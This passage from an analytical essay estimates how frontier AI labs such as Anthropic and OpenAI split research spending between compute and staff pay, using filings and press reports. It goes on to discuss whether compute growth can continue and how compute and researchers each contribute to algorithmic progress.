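The $5.93 billion also includes staff use of Claude. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of this use at customer prices first exceeded monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. Those costs averaged about $150 million a month in the first half of the year. Anthropic spends roughly 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so $150 million of use would have cost it little more than $20 million, compared with about $1 billion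 a month for all research and internal compute. Staff use therefore added little to the first-half total, but it may add much more in the third quarter because it was growing very quickly.

### What Anthropic pays its staff

Anthropic's personnel costs for all employees were $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $1.711 billion in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. Dividing research and internal compute by this amount gives:

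5.93 / 3.1 ≈ 1.9

If researchers and engineers received 60 percent of all pay, R would be 3.2. The 60 percent is the same unsupported guess that Sevilla and colleagues made for OpenAI, and press reports of the filing contain no breakdown that could replace it.

Most of Anthropic's pay is stock. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports stock-based compensation of $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $286 million a year earlier and $1.2 billion in all of 2025. Excluding stock reduces first-half pay to about $0.9 billion and raises the ratio from 1.9 to 6.6.

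Even the figure with stock is too low, because it leaves out Anthropic's restricted stock units, a large award that promises employees shares. Most of these units require four years of service, and they also depend on the company going public. Accounting rules allow a company to record no expense for such units until going public is probable, so Anthropic had recorded nothing for them by the end of June. If it had gone public then, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for work employees had already done.

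Adding the whole amount to first-half pay would overstate it, because some of that work dates from before 2026. Pay would rise to $6.0 billion and the ratio would fall to 1.0. Another method gives a similar ratio. The units that Anthropic had granted by June will eventually cost it about $26.6 billion. Spread evenly over four years, that is $3.3 billion per half-year, and the ratio becomes 0.9.

So in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent between one and two times as much on research compute as on pay for its whole staff. Counting only researchers' pay would raise R to between 1.6 and 3.2, under the 60 percent assumption.

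### A jump in the third quarter

Anthropic's total compute bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 5.8 times its personnel costs. In the second quarter, Tom's Hardware put revenue at $2.08 per dollar of compute, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. Personnel costs that quarter were $1.857 billion, so the ratio was about 3.0. Between the two quarters, compute spending rose by more than 75 percent while recorded personnel costs fell by 8 percent.

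A large part of the increase may reflect higher prices. According to Rijo, $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for compute under short-term contracts. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but has not said how much more. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the same capacity would have cost $2.5 billion under multi-year contracts, the total bill would have been $7.4 billion, and the ratio would have been 4.3.

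Anthropic spent about $2.05 billion on compute and $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025, a ratio of 4.2. The ratio rose to 5.8 over the following year because compute spending grew 4.8-fold, faster than personnel spending. The number of employees grew about 2.7-fold, to around 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and recorded pay per employee rose by about 30 percent.

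Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for matching employees' charitable donations. The personnel figure cannot include this charge, because the charge is larger. If the matching is considered an employee benefit, adding it to personnel spending reduces the ratio for the quarter from 5.8 to 2.7. However, matching is no incentive for staff who do not plan to donate, so including the full charge probably overstates its value as pay.

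### The earlier estimate for Anthropic in 2025

Before the S-1 became public, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from articles in The Information. It started from a forecast of $4.5 billion in revenue and $5.2 billion in losses, which implied costs of $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion was for training, which Epoch AI treated as research compute, and $2.7 billion was for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and all other costs.

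The filing supersedes this estimate. Actual operating costs were $12.65 billion. Compute was $7.33 billion, about $0.5 billion more than Epoch AI's two compute figures combined. Most of the difference in total costs probably arises because the forecast was for EBITDA, a measure of profit that companies often adjust to exclude stock pay and one-off costs. Adding $1.2 billion of stock pay and the $1.5 billion settlement to the estimated $9.7 billion gives $12.4 billion, close to the actual figure.

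Epoch AI's estimate of $4.1 billion for research compute may still have been about right. Research and internal use took 51 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and 66 percent a year later. If the share for the whole of 2025 was between these two, that compute cost between $3.8 billion and $4.9 billion. But dividing the $4.1 billion by Epoch AI's $2.9 billion does not give R, because the $2.9 billion includes much more than pay.

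### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*), so its 2025 figures still depend on the leaked audited accounts that Zitron described. Those accounts show total costs of $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from capefearadvisors, puts Microsoft's share of the $34 billion at close to half.

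Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so the $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft is the best available figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. The figure may include some services other than compute, and it leaves out compute from other suppliers.

The other $8.59 billion of research and development spending went to researchers, data, other cloud providers and everything else. Even if all of it had gone to researchers' pay, R would have been 1.2.

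Pay was probably much less than that. In 2025 OpenAI awarded $6 billion in stock, about $1.5 million per employee, and paid $1.5 billion in salaries and benefits, for a total of $7.5 billion. If 60 percent went to researchers and engineers, research pay was $4.5 billion and R was about 2.4. If OpenAI also spent the remaining $4.1 billion of its research budget on compute from other suppliers, R was 3.3. The stock figure counts awards, not the recorded expense.

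R for 2025 was therefore between 1.2 and 3.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 for 2024. The ranges overlap too much to show whether R rose. The ratio of research compute to the pay of all staff appears to have risen slightly, from 1.0 to 1.4, but the 2024 figure comes from documents for investors and the 2025 figure from payments to one supplier. With Sevilla and colleagues' lower estimate for 2025, $8.3 billion, the increase almost disappears.

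### Google, Meta and xAI

Three of the largest buyers of AI chips are missing from the series. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta each report research and development spending for the whole company, including work on advertising systems, self-driving cars or headsets. They also report capital expenditure, but their data centres run search engines and social networks as well as AI research. Google's data centres also serve outside customers such as Anthropic, whose commitments to Google's cloud had reached $121.3 billion by November 2026, according to Rijo.

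DeepMind's UK accounts do not show all of Google's spending on its AI laboratories. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and much of the combined organisation works outside the UK.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and it rents chips to competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available. Spending on xAI's data centres would therefore be a poor measure of its research compute. To calculate R for any of the three companies, an outsider would need to know how much of its compute goes to AI research and what it pays the people doing that research.

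### The series as a whole

The table lists the available figures in order. "At least" and "at most" mark limits that follow from a company's total costs or from how an estimate treats uncertain items.

| Laboratory and period | Compute | Pay | Ratio | What the figures include | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | Under $4 million | Over $7 million | Under 0.6 | All costs except pay; all staff | Tax return, reported by the press |
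| DeepMind, 2018 | At most £175 million | About £400 million | At most 0.4 | All costs except staff; all staff and related costs | Company accounts |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | At most $159 million | At least 2.7 | All compute; all other costs | S-1, reported by the press |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $3.1 billion | 1.6 | Research compute; 60% of salaries and stock | Estimate from press reports |
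| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | At most $0.97 billion | At least 1.2 | Research and internal compute; all costs except compute | Estimate from unaudited figures |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 2.5 | Research compute; all staff | Prospectus |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 3.0 | Research compute; all staff | Prospectus |
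| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $0.49 billion | 4.2 | All compute; all staff | Unaudited S-1 figures, reported by the press |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion | At most $3.8 billion | At least 1.9 | All compute; all other costs except the settlement | S-1, reported by the press |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $4.5 billion | 2.4 | Research payments to Microsoft; 60% of salaries and stock | Leaked audited accounts; pay estimated |
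| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $3.1 billion | At least 1.9 | Research and internal compute; all staff, without unrecorded stock | Estimate from unaudited figures |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $1.71 billion | 5.8 | All compute; all staff, without unrecorded stock | Unaudited S-1 figures, reported by the press |

The change from below 1 to above 1 is real, and better data would show a larger gap. In the rows for 2016 and 2018, every cost except pay is counted as compute, so those ratios are upper bounds. In the row for Anthropic in 2023, every cost except compute is counted as pay, so that ratio is a lower bound.

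These rows compare different companies, but OpenAI appears at both ends of the period. Its ratio was below 0.6 in 2016, when it had no stock to give its employees. In 2024 the ratio was 1.0, even with the salaries and stock of the entire staff included. Cottier and colleagues estimate ratios from 1 to about 2.4 for individual models from 2020 to 2023, which suggests that spending on compute had risen to match pay by around 2020.

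There is much less evidence of a rise since 2023. Counting all compute, Anthropic's ratio rose from 2.9 in the first half of 2026 to 5.8 in the third quarter, and higher prices for short-term compute may explain much of that increase. A lower first-half figure, 1.9, counts only research and internal compute, so it is not comparable with the third-quarter figure. The best estimates of R for the two American laboratories in 2024, 2025 and 2026 all fall between about 1 and 3.3. Spending on research compute grew enormously during this time, but pay grew quickly too.

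Anthropic's next accounts will contain another break, because the company will start recording the expense of its restricted stock units in the quarter it completes its listing, beginning with a charge for past work. A $2.9 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 would have reduced that quarter's ratio from 5.8 to 2.1, with no change in the number of chips or researchers.

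## What drove the growth of research compute, and how long it can last

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 630 times as much. Its ratio of compute to pay rose over the same years, but a shift of money from people to chips explains only a small part of the increase. An identity separates the possible causes:

K = sB / r

The quantity of research compute a laboratory buys is K = sB/r, where B is its research budget (research compute spending plus researcher pay), s is the share of that budget spent on compute, and r is the price of a unit of compute, such as a chip-hour or a FLOP. Research compute can therefore grow because the budget grows, the compute share rises, or compute gets cheaper.

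Here is an invented example. A laboratory has a research budget of $100 million and spends 20 percent of it on compute, at $4 per chip-hour, so it buys 5 million chip-hours. Some years later, the budget is $1 billion, the compute share is 80 percent and the price is $2. The laboratory now buys 400 million chip-hours, 80 times as many:

10 (budget) × 4 (share) × 2 (price) = 80

Spending on pay also rose, from $80 million to $200 million, so the laboratory could shift its budget towards compute without dismissing anyone. But it cannot repeat the fourfold gain from raising compute's share of the budget. Going from 80 to 100 percent would multiply compute by only 1.25 and leave nothing for researchers. Gains from a larger budget or a lower price of compute have no such arithmetic limit.

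### How much came from each source

Counting all of OpenAI's 2017 costs except its cloud bill as researcher pay gives a research budget of about $32 million, with about 25 percent going to compute. The true share was probably higher, since some of those other costs were not pay, so this assumption makes the later rise in the share look as large as possible. The table compares 2017 with the best estimate for 2024, and adds two more recent periods.

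| Laboratory and period | Growth of budget | Growth of compute share | Growth of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2024 | About 250-fold | At most about 2.5-fold | About 630-fold |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 1.1-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold | 1.06-fold | 4.8-fold |

The Anthropic row covers all compute and all staff, because the quarterly figures do not separate out research. Compute's share of the two combined rose only from 81 to 85 percent that year, though the change looks larger as a ratio of compute to pay, which rose from 4.2 to 5.8.

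Cheaper compute probably contributed more to the growth of OpenAI's research compute than the change in share did. If each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, seven years of improvement would contribute another factor of 6, and the quantity of research compute would have grown about 4,000-fold.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why budgets grew. Investors gave OpenAI billions largely because it could turn the money into compute. A laboratory that could only hire researchers would have struggled to spend that much and might never have raised it.

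### Current growth rates

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. These rates include compute for customers, so research compute can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research compute spending therefore only about doubled in a year when its total compute spending tripled. Anthropic's research compute spending grew faster than its total compute spending from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

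Staff numbers are growing more slowly than compute spending. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026. OpenAI's grew about 1.8-fold a year in the second half of 2025, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts Google DeepMind's growth at 1.4-fold. But pay per person has also been rising. Anthropic's recorded personnel costs grew 3.5-fold in a year, not much less than its compute spending did.

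AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's data on large AI supercomputers point to a similar rate. The purchase cost of the leading machines doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine months. Those are annual increases of 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold, which work out to 33 percent more performance per dollar each year. OpenAI's growth also fits, since its computing power quadrupled in 2025 while its compute bill tripled. These checks are not fully independent, because they all rely on Epoch AI's data and on the chips' peak speeds.

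However, renting a GPU for an hour cost laboratories about 30 percent more in May 2026 than at the start of the year. Rent depends on how scarce chips are, so the rent on every chip can rise even while newer chips offer more speed for their purchase price. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes of the current shortage.

Anthropic's contract for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre gives an idea of how much scarcity can raise the price of compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, an hour of H100-equivalent compute would cost $5.70, compared with a general price of about $2 in 2024. The true price is lower, but the capacity at the second site is not public, so the difference is unknown.

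Chips may also become more expensive to make. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Measured growth in compute also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For a laboratory that spends much of its research compute generating text, for synthetic data or reinforcement learning, costs may therefore have fallen faster than the price per FLOP.

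All this makes r the least certain term for a recent year. Anthropic's spending on research and internal compute grew 4.9-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If its price per unit fell in line with the long-run trend, the quantity of compute grew 6.4-fold. If the price rose by 30 percent, the quantity grew 3.8-fold. The filing does not give unit prices, but Anthropic buys most of its compute under long contracts, so the sudden rise in rents probably affected only part of its bill.

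The compute share is also poorly known, since neither company publishes what it pays its researchers. That matters less for growth, because once compute is well over half of the budget, even a large error about pay changes the possible gain from raising the share by less than a factor of two. Future growth depends mostly on whether total compute spending can keep rising, and that is the best-documented number, at least at Anthropic.

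### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

People have predicted for years that the growth of research compute could not last. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Later that year Ryan Carey, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

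The arithmetic supported his view. Even if chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the cost of the largest run would still grow almost ninefold a year. If the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, the largest in 2026 would cost about $39 trillion. That is a third of the world's annual output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives as $118 trillion.

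In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in AI compute would slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused delays in moving data between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all of these problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth. It also thought the slowdown might already have begun. It therefore advised governments to focus on attracting and training researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

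Since 2020, however, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent range of four to six, according to Epoch AI. CSET's figure for the earlier period, a 600,000-fold increase between a 2012 model and a 2020 one, works out to 5.3-fold a year, so growth continued at about the same pace after the forecast. Carey was still right about the trend he was answering, because fivefold a year is far below the 11.5-fold rate in *AI and Compute*.

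This comparison has weaknesses. CSET's endpoints include other kinds of AI, and there is little data on the largest closed models after early 2025. The comparison also covers only final training runs, which can shrink while total research compute grows, as probably happened with GPT-5.

All three of CSET's obstacles were real, but companies found ways to ease them. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Builders also put far more chips in one place, which helps train a single large model. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

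The money came from customers and from investors who expected more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Both forecasts were made before ChatGPT, when no laboratory had revenue near this scale. Showing that compute will become unaffordable requires forecasting the budget as well as the cost, and the budget has been harder to predict.

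### Can the laboratories pay for another few years?

The same kind of extrapolation again gives impossible numbers, this time within a few years. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $40 billion on an annual basis. If it keeps quadrupling each year, it will reach about $160 billion in 2027, $630 billion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029. For comparison, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the combined capital expenditure of nine of the world's largest cloud companies will be $957 billion in 2026 and a little over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

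The next year of growth looks fairly secure because Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Its compute expenses over the previous twelve months were about $22 billion. If payments and expenses roughly coincide, existing contracts alone would more than triple that amount.

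After that, the contracts give much less assurance of rapid growth. Mint reports that the commitments total $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first $70 billion leaves about $380 billion for a little over three years, or less than $120 billion a year on average. The contracts signed so far therefore amount to a tripling followed by much slower growth, though Anthropic can sign more.

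OpenAI's plans also imply that its compute spending will grow more slowly. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. If its compute spending tripled again in 2027 and in 2028, it would spend $650 billion in those three years, more than the plan's total. OpenAI could revise the plan upward, for example if its revenue grew faster than expected.

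Whether the laboratories can meet even these commitments depends on revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* warns that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation, and that the company could then struggle to honour its contracts. Still, growth of 47 percent a quarter amounts to 4.7-fold a year, about as fast as its compute spending grew in the year to the third quarter. Anthropic also says that demand exceeded its available compute, so a shortage of chips may explain part of the slowdown.

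Some of the contracts would also be easy to leave. Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. But its contracts with Amazon and Google set minimum payments that it owes however much compute it uses. If revenue disappoints, those payments will leave less money for salaries and everything else in the budget.

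### Who lends the money

Debt lets laboratories expand without having the full price of a data centre in hand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Investors lend to a company set up for this one deal. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips can be leased to someone else or sold, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have Broadcom's support and pays 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent for the largest supported portion.

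Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. The unsupported loan is the best evidence for this, since some investors accepted the risk of Anthropic failing. But that loan is small, and the whole $50 billion is less than 6 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend this kind of financing to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to $690 billion of loans, and Broadcom could not guarantee most of them as easily as it guaranteed $30 billion. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt both Broadcom and Anthropic, weakening the guarantee when lenders most needed it.

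Much of the money comes from the large cloud companies, and their spare cash is running out. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Meta's free cash flow fell from $26 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.2 billion a year later, according to InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026).

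*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That spending estimate looks low, because Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* gives about $800 billion for five companies in 2026 alone and more than $1 trillion for the major data centre operators in 2027. If those forecasts are right, the gap will probably be wider. Profitable companies can borrow to fill it, but further growth then depends on lenders as well as their own earnings.

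Forecasts of capital expenditure have been too low before, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions that spending will peak soon. According to Mint, analysts' estimates for the 2027 financial year have risen by an average of 183 percent since they were first made, compared with a typical revision of 33 percent over the past decade.

Compute will not necessarily exceed forecasts by as much as spending does. Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of Meta's latest spending increase to more expensive components, especially memory. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) also lists higher equipment costs among the reasons for TrendForce's forecast. In the identity, a spending increase caused by higher prices raises sB and r together and leaves K unchanged.

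### Taking a larger part of the world's compute

An AI lab can increase its compute faster than the industry as a whole by renting chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses. The two companies could therefore keep expanding their compute rapidly for a few years even if chip production did not speed up.

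This gain has a ceiling, as the compute share does. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five.

More recent data suggest that the room for growth could run out sooner. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total compute grew at that rate, the same two laboratories would reach 80 percent of it in about three years. That is unlikely because Google and Meta need much of their own capacity and other users hold long contracts. Fourfold growth therefore seems plausible through 2027 but hard to sustain until 2029.

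Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, the growth of their compute depends on total production. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if it only doubled, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of the world's current output. If compute became only 30 percent cheaper each year, expenditure would eventually have to triple annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

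Physical limits could slow production even if the money were available. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion of upfront investment, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Reaching 12 gigawatts would require about $380 billion of investment in construction and equipment, mostly by OpenAI's suppliers, and the electricity to run it all. In June 2026, the US energy regulator FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one chip, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

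Serving customers may also take compute away from research. The number of tokens (pieces of text) that the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. When chips are short, using a dollar of compute for an experiment may therefore mean losing several dollars in sales. The $7 figure is an average, and the next customer may bring in less, but it gives managers a strong reason to move chips out of research. Research compute could then grow more slowly even while total compute kept growing quickly.

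None of these limits would stop growth suddenly, because data centres take time to fill and chips last for years. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invest in 2026 to take effect in 2027 or later, according to Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*.

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has tripled over the past year, from 1 unit to 3, and that capital expenditure then stays flat. If chips improve by 30 percent a year and none wear out, the next year's purchases add 2.6 units, and the stock grows 1.9-fold. Growth slows to 1.6-fold and then 1.5-fold in the next two years, and gradually approaches 1.3-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve.

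## How much compute and researchers each contribute to progress

If research compute grows more slowly, the effect on AI progress depends on how much of that progress came from compute. Economists study this with a research production function, a formula that gives research output from the compute and labour used. In Whitfill and Wu's version, compute and researchers combine into "research effort", which then produces better algorithms. Spending shares are evidence about how compute and researchers combine, but not about how much progress the resulting effort brings.

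### From spending shares to research effort

Research effort, F, depends on the amount of research compute, K (in FLOP, not dollars), and the number of researchers, L. We can't observe F directly, so we can't measure how much it would rise with one percent more compute. But we can infer this from a laboratory's budget if two conditions hold.

One assumption is that the laboratory minimises cost, so the last dollar it spends on chips adds as much effort as the last dollar it spends on people. The other is constant returns to scale, meaning that one percent more chips and one percent more people together give one percent more effort.

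If a laboratory spends $300 million on compute and $100 million on pay, one percent more compute costs $3 million and one percent more labour costs $1 million. Since the last dollar is equally productive in both uses, the extra compute adds three times as much effort as the extra labour. Together they add one percent to effort, so compute adds 0.75 percent and labour 0.25 percent, in proportion to their shares of spending.

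Cunningham and colleagues prove the general case. Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the cost of a researcher. A laboratory that minimises cost chooses K and L so that each input's price is proportional to the effort that one more unit would add. Compute's share of spending is then:

s = rK / (rK + wL) = (∂F/∂K × K) / (∂F/∂K × K + ∂F/∂L × L) = ∂F/∂K × K/F

The last step uses constant returns, which make the denominator equal to F. The result is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, which is the percentage gain in effort from one percent more compute.

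Assuming constant returns does not limit the analysis here. Effort has no natural unit, so the formula that turns effort into progress can account for any increasing or decreasing returns. The assumption of cost minimisation, however, can fail.

If each input's share is its weight, the growth of effort is a weighted average of the growth of the inputs:

ln(growth of F) = s × ln(growth of K) + (1 − s) × ln(growth of L)

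Suppose compute grows 4-fold in a year and the number of researchers 1.7-fold. With s = 0.75, the formula gives 0.75 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 0.53 = 1.04 + 0.13 = 1.17. Effort therefore grows 3.2-fold, and compute accounts for 1.04/1.17, or 89 percent, of the growth. The table repeats the calculation for other values of s.

| Compute share (s) | Growth of effort | Part from compute | Part from researchers |
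|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1-fold | 47% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2.6-fold | 72% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 3.2-fold | 89% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 3.7-fold | 96% | 4% |

The best estimates of R for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 range from about 1 to 3.3, which corresponds to values of s between 0.5 and 0.77. These estimates include final training runs, which do not belong in K, but excluding them makes little difference. For OpenAI in 2024, excluding them lowers s from 0.62 to about 0.6.

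Compute accounts for most of the growth in effort even at s = 0.5, because it grew faster. The percentages describe growth, not how much a laboratory needs its researchers, without whom it would get nothing done. With s = 0.75, a laboratory that froze hiring would still have increased its effort 2.8-fold, while one that hired as planned but bought no extra compute would have increased it only 1.1-fold. Both figures assume that the weights stay the same as the mix of inputs changes. Whether they do depends on how easily one input can replace the other.

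### From effort to progress

Doubling research effort need not double progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate of:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the compute efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for the difficulty of doing research in parallel, since two teams may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort produces improvements only twice as fast. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because the easiest ideas are already in use.

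When algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate, the two exponents reduce to one number, the return to research:

return to research = ln(growth of A) / ln(growth of F) = λ / (1 − φ)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return on research effort at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. At that return, a laboratory has to triple its effort every year to keep tripling its efficiency. If λ and φ are both 0.5, which gives a return of 1, and effort stops growing, progress slows from 3-fold a year to 1.7-fold by the time efficiency has risen another fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress also takes ever more research in other industries, as different as farming and semiconductors.

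Their estimate does not depend on s, the weight on compute, because they assume that compute and labour both grow threefold, and a weighted average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights. If compute instead grows 4-fold and labour 1.7-fold, the return is 0.94 with s = 0.75 and 1.15 with s = 0.5.

Compute also contributes to progress through larger final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers both these runs and experiments when forecasting the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete. In its main model, better algorithms come only from experiment compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. When researchers are included as a second input, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45 percent. This implies that compute accounts for roughly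 90 percent of the growth and the expansion of research staff for the other 10 percent. If a shortage of compute also slowed hiring, the reduction would again be 50 percent.

### An estimate from computer vision

Researchers can also estimate the weights without looking at budgets, by comparing projects that used different amounts of compute and talent. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) does this with data on 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model was tested on one of two standard computer vision benchmarks: ImageNet, which involves sorting images into 1,000 categories, or MS COCO, which involves finding objects in pictures.

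They measured a model's progress against the usual baselines of its time, adding the proportional gain in accuracy to the proportional cut in errors. A model that raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent scores 0.05 for the gain in accuracy and 0.22 for cutting errors from 20 to 16 percent, or 0.27 in total. They worked out the compute from the papers' descriptions of training.

Talent was harder to measure, because a headcount treats a new student and a leading scientist alike. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations, and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it, from its authors' track records. The network had to compress its information about the authors into a single number, which served as the measure of the team's "human capital". On papers outside the training set, this number explained more than 55 percent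 of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

They then compared models from the same year, so that every team could build on the same published ideas. Across both tests, projects with one percent more compute made about 0.15 to 0.18 percent more progress, and projects with one percent more human capital made 0.28 to 0.30 percent more. The weight of compute, which is its effect divided by the sum of the two effects, was between 29 and 44 percent in different versions of the analysis, so human capital contributed more. Equipment accounts for 3 to 20 percent of research spending in other American science and engineering fields, which suggests that deep learning research relied unusually heavily on capital.

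The two effects add up to less than 0.5, so doubling both inputs raised a project's progress by less than 40 percent. This is a sign of the diminishing returns that λ represents, though for single projects rather than a whole laboratory.

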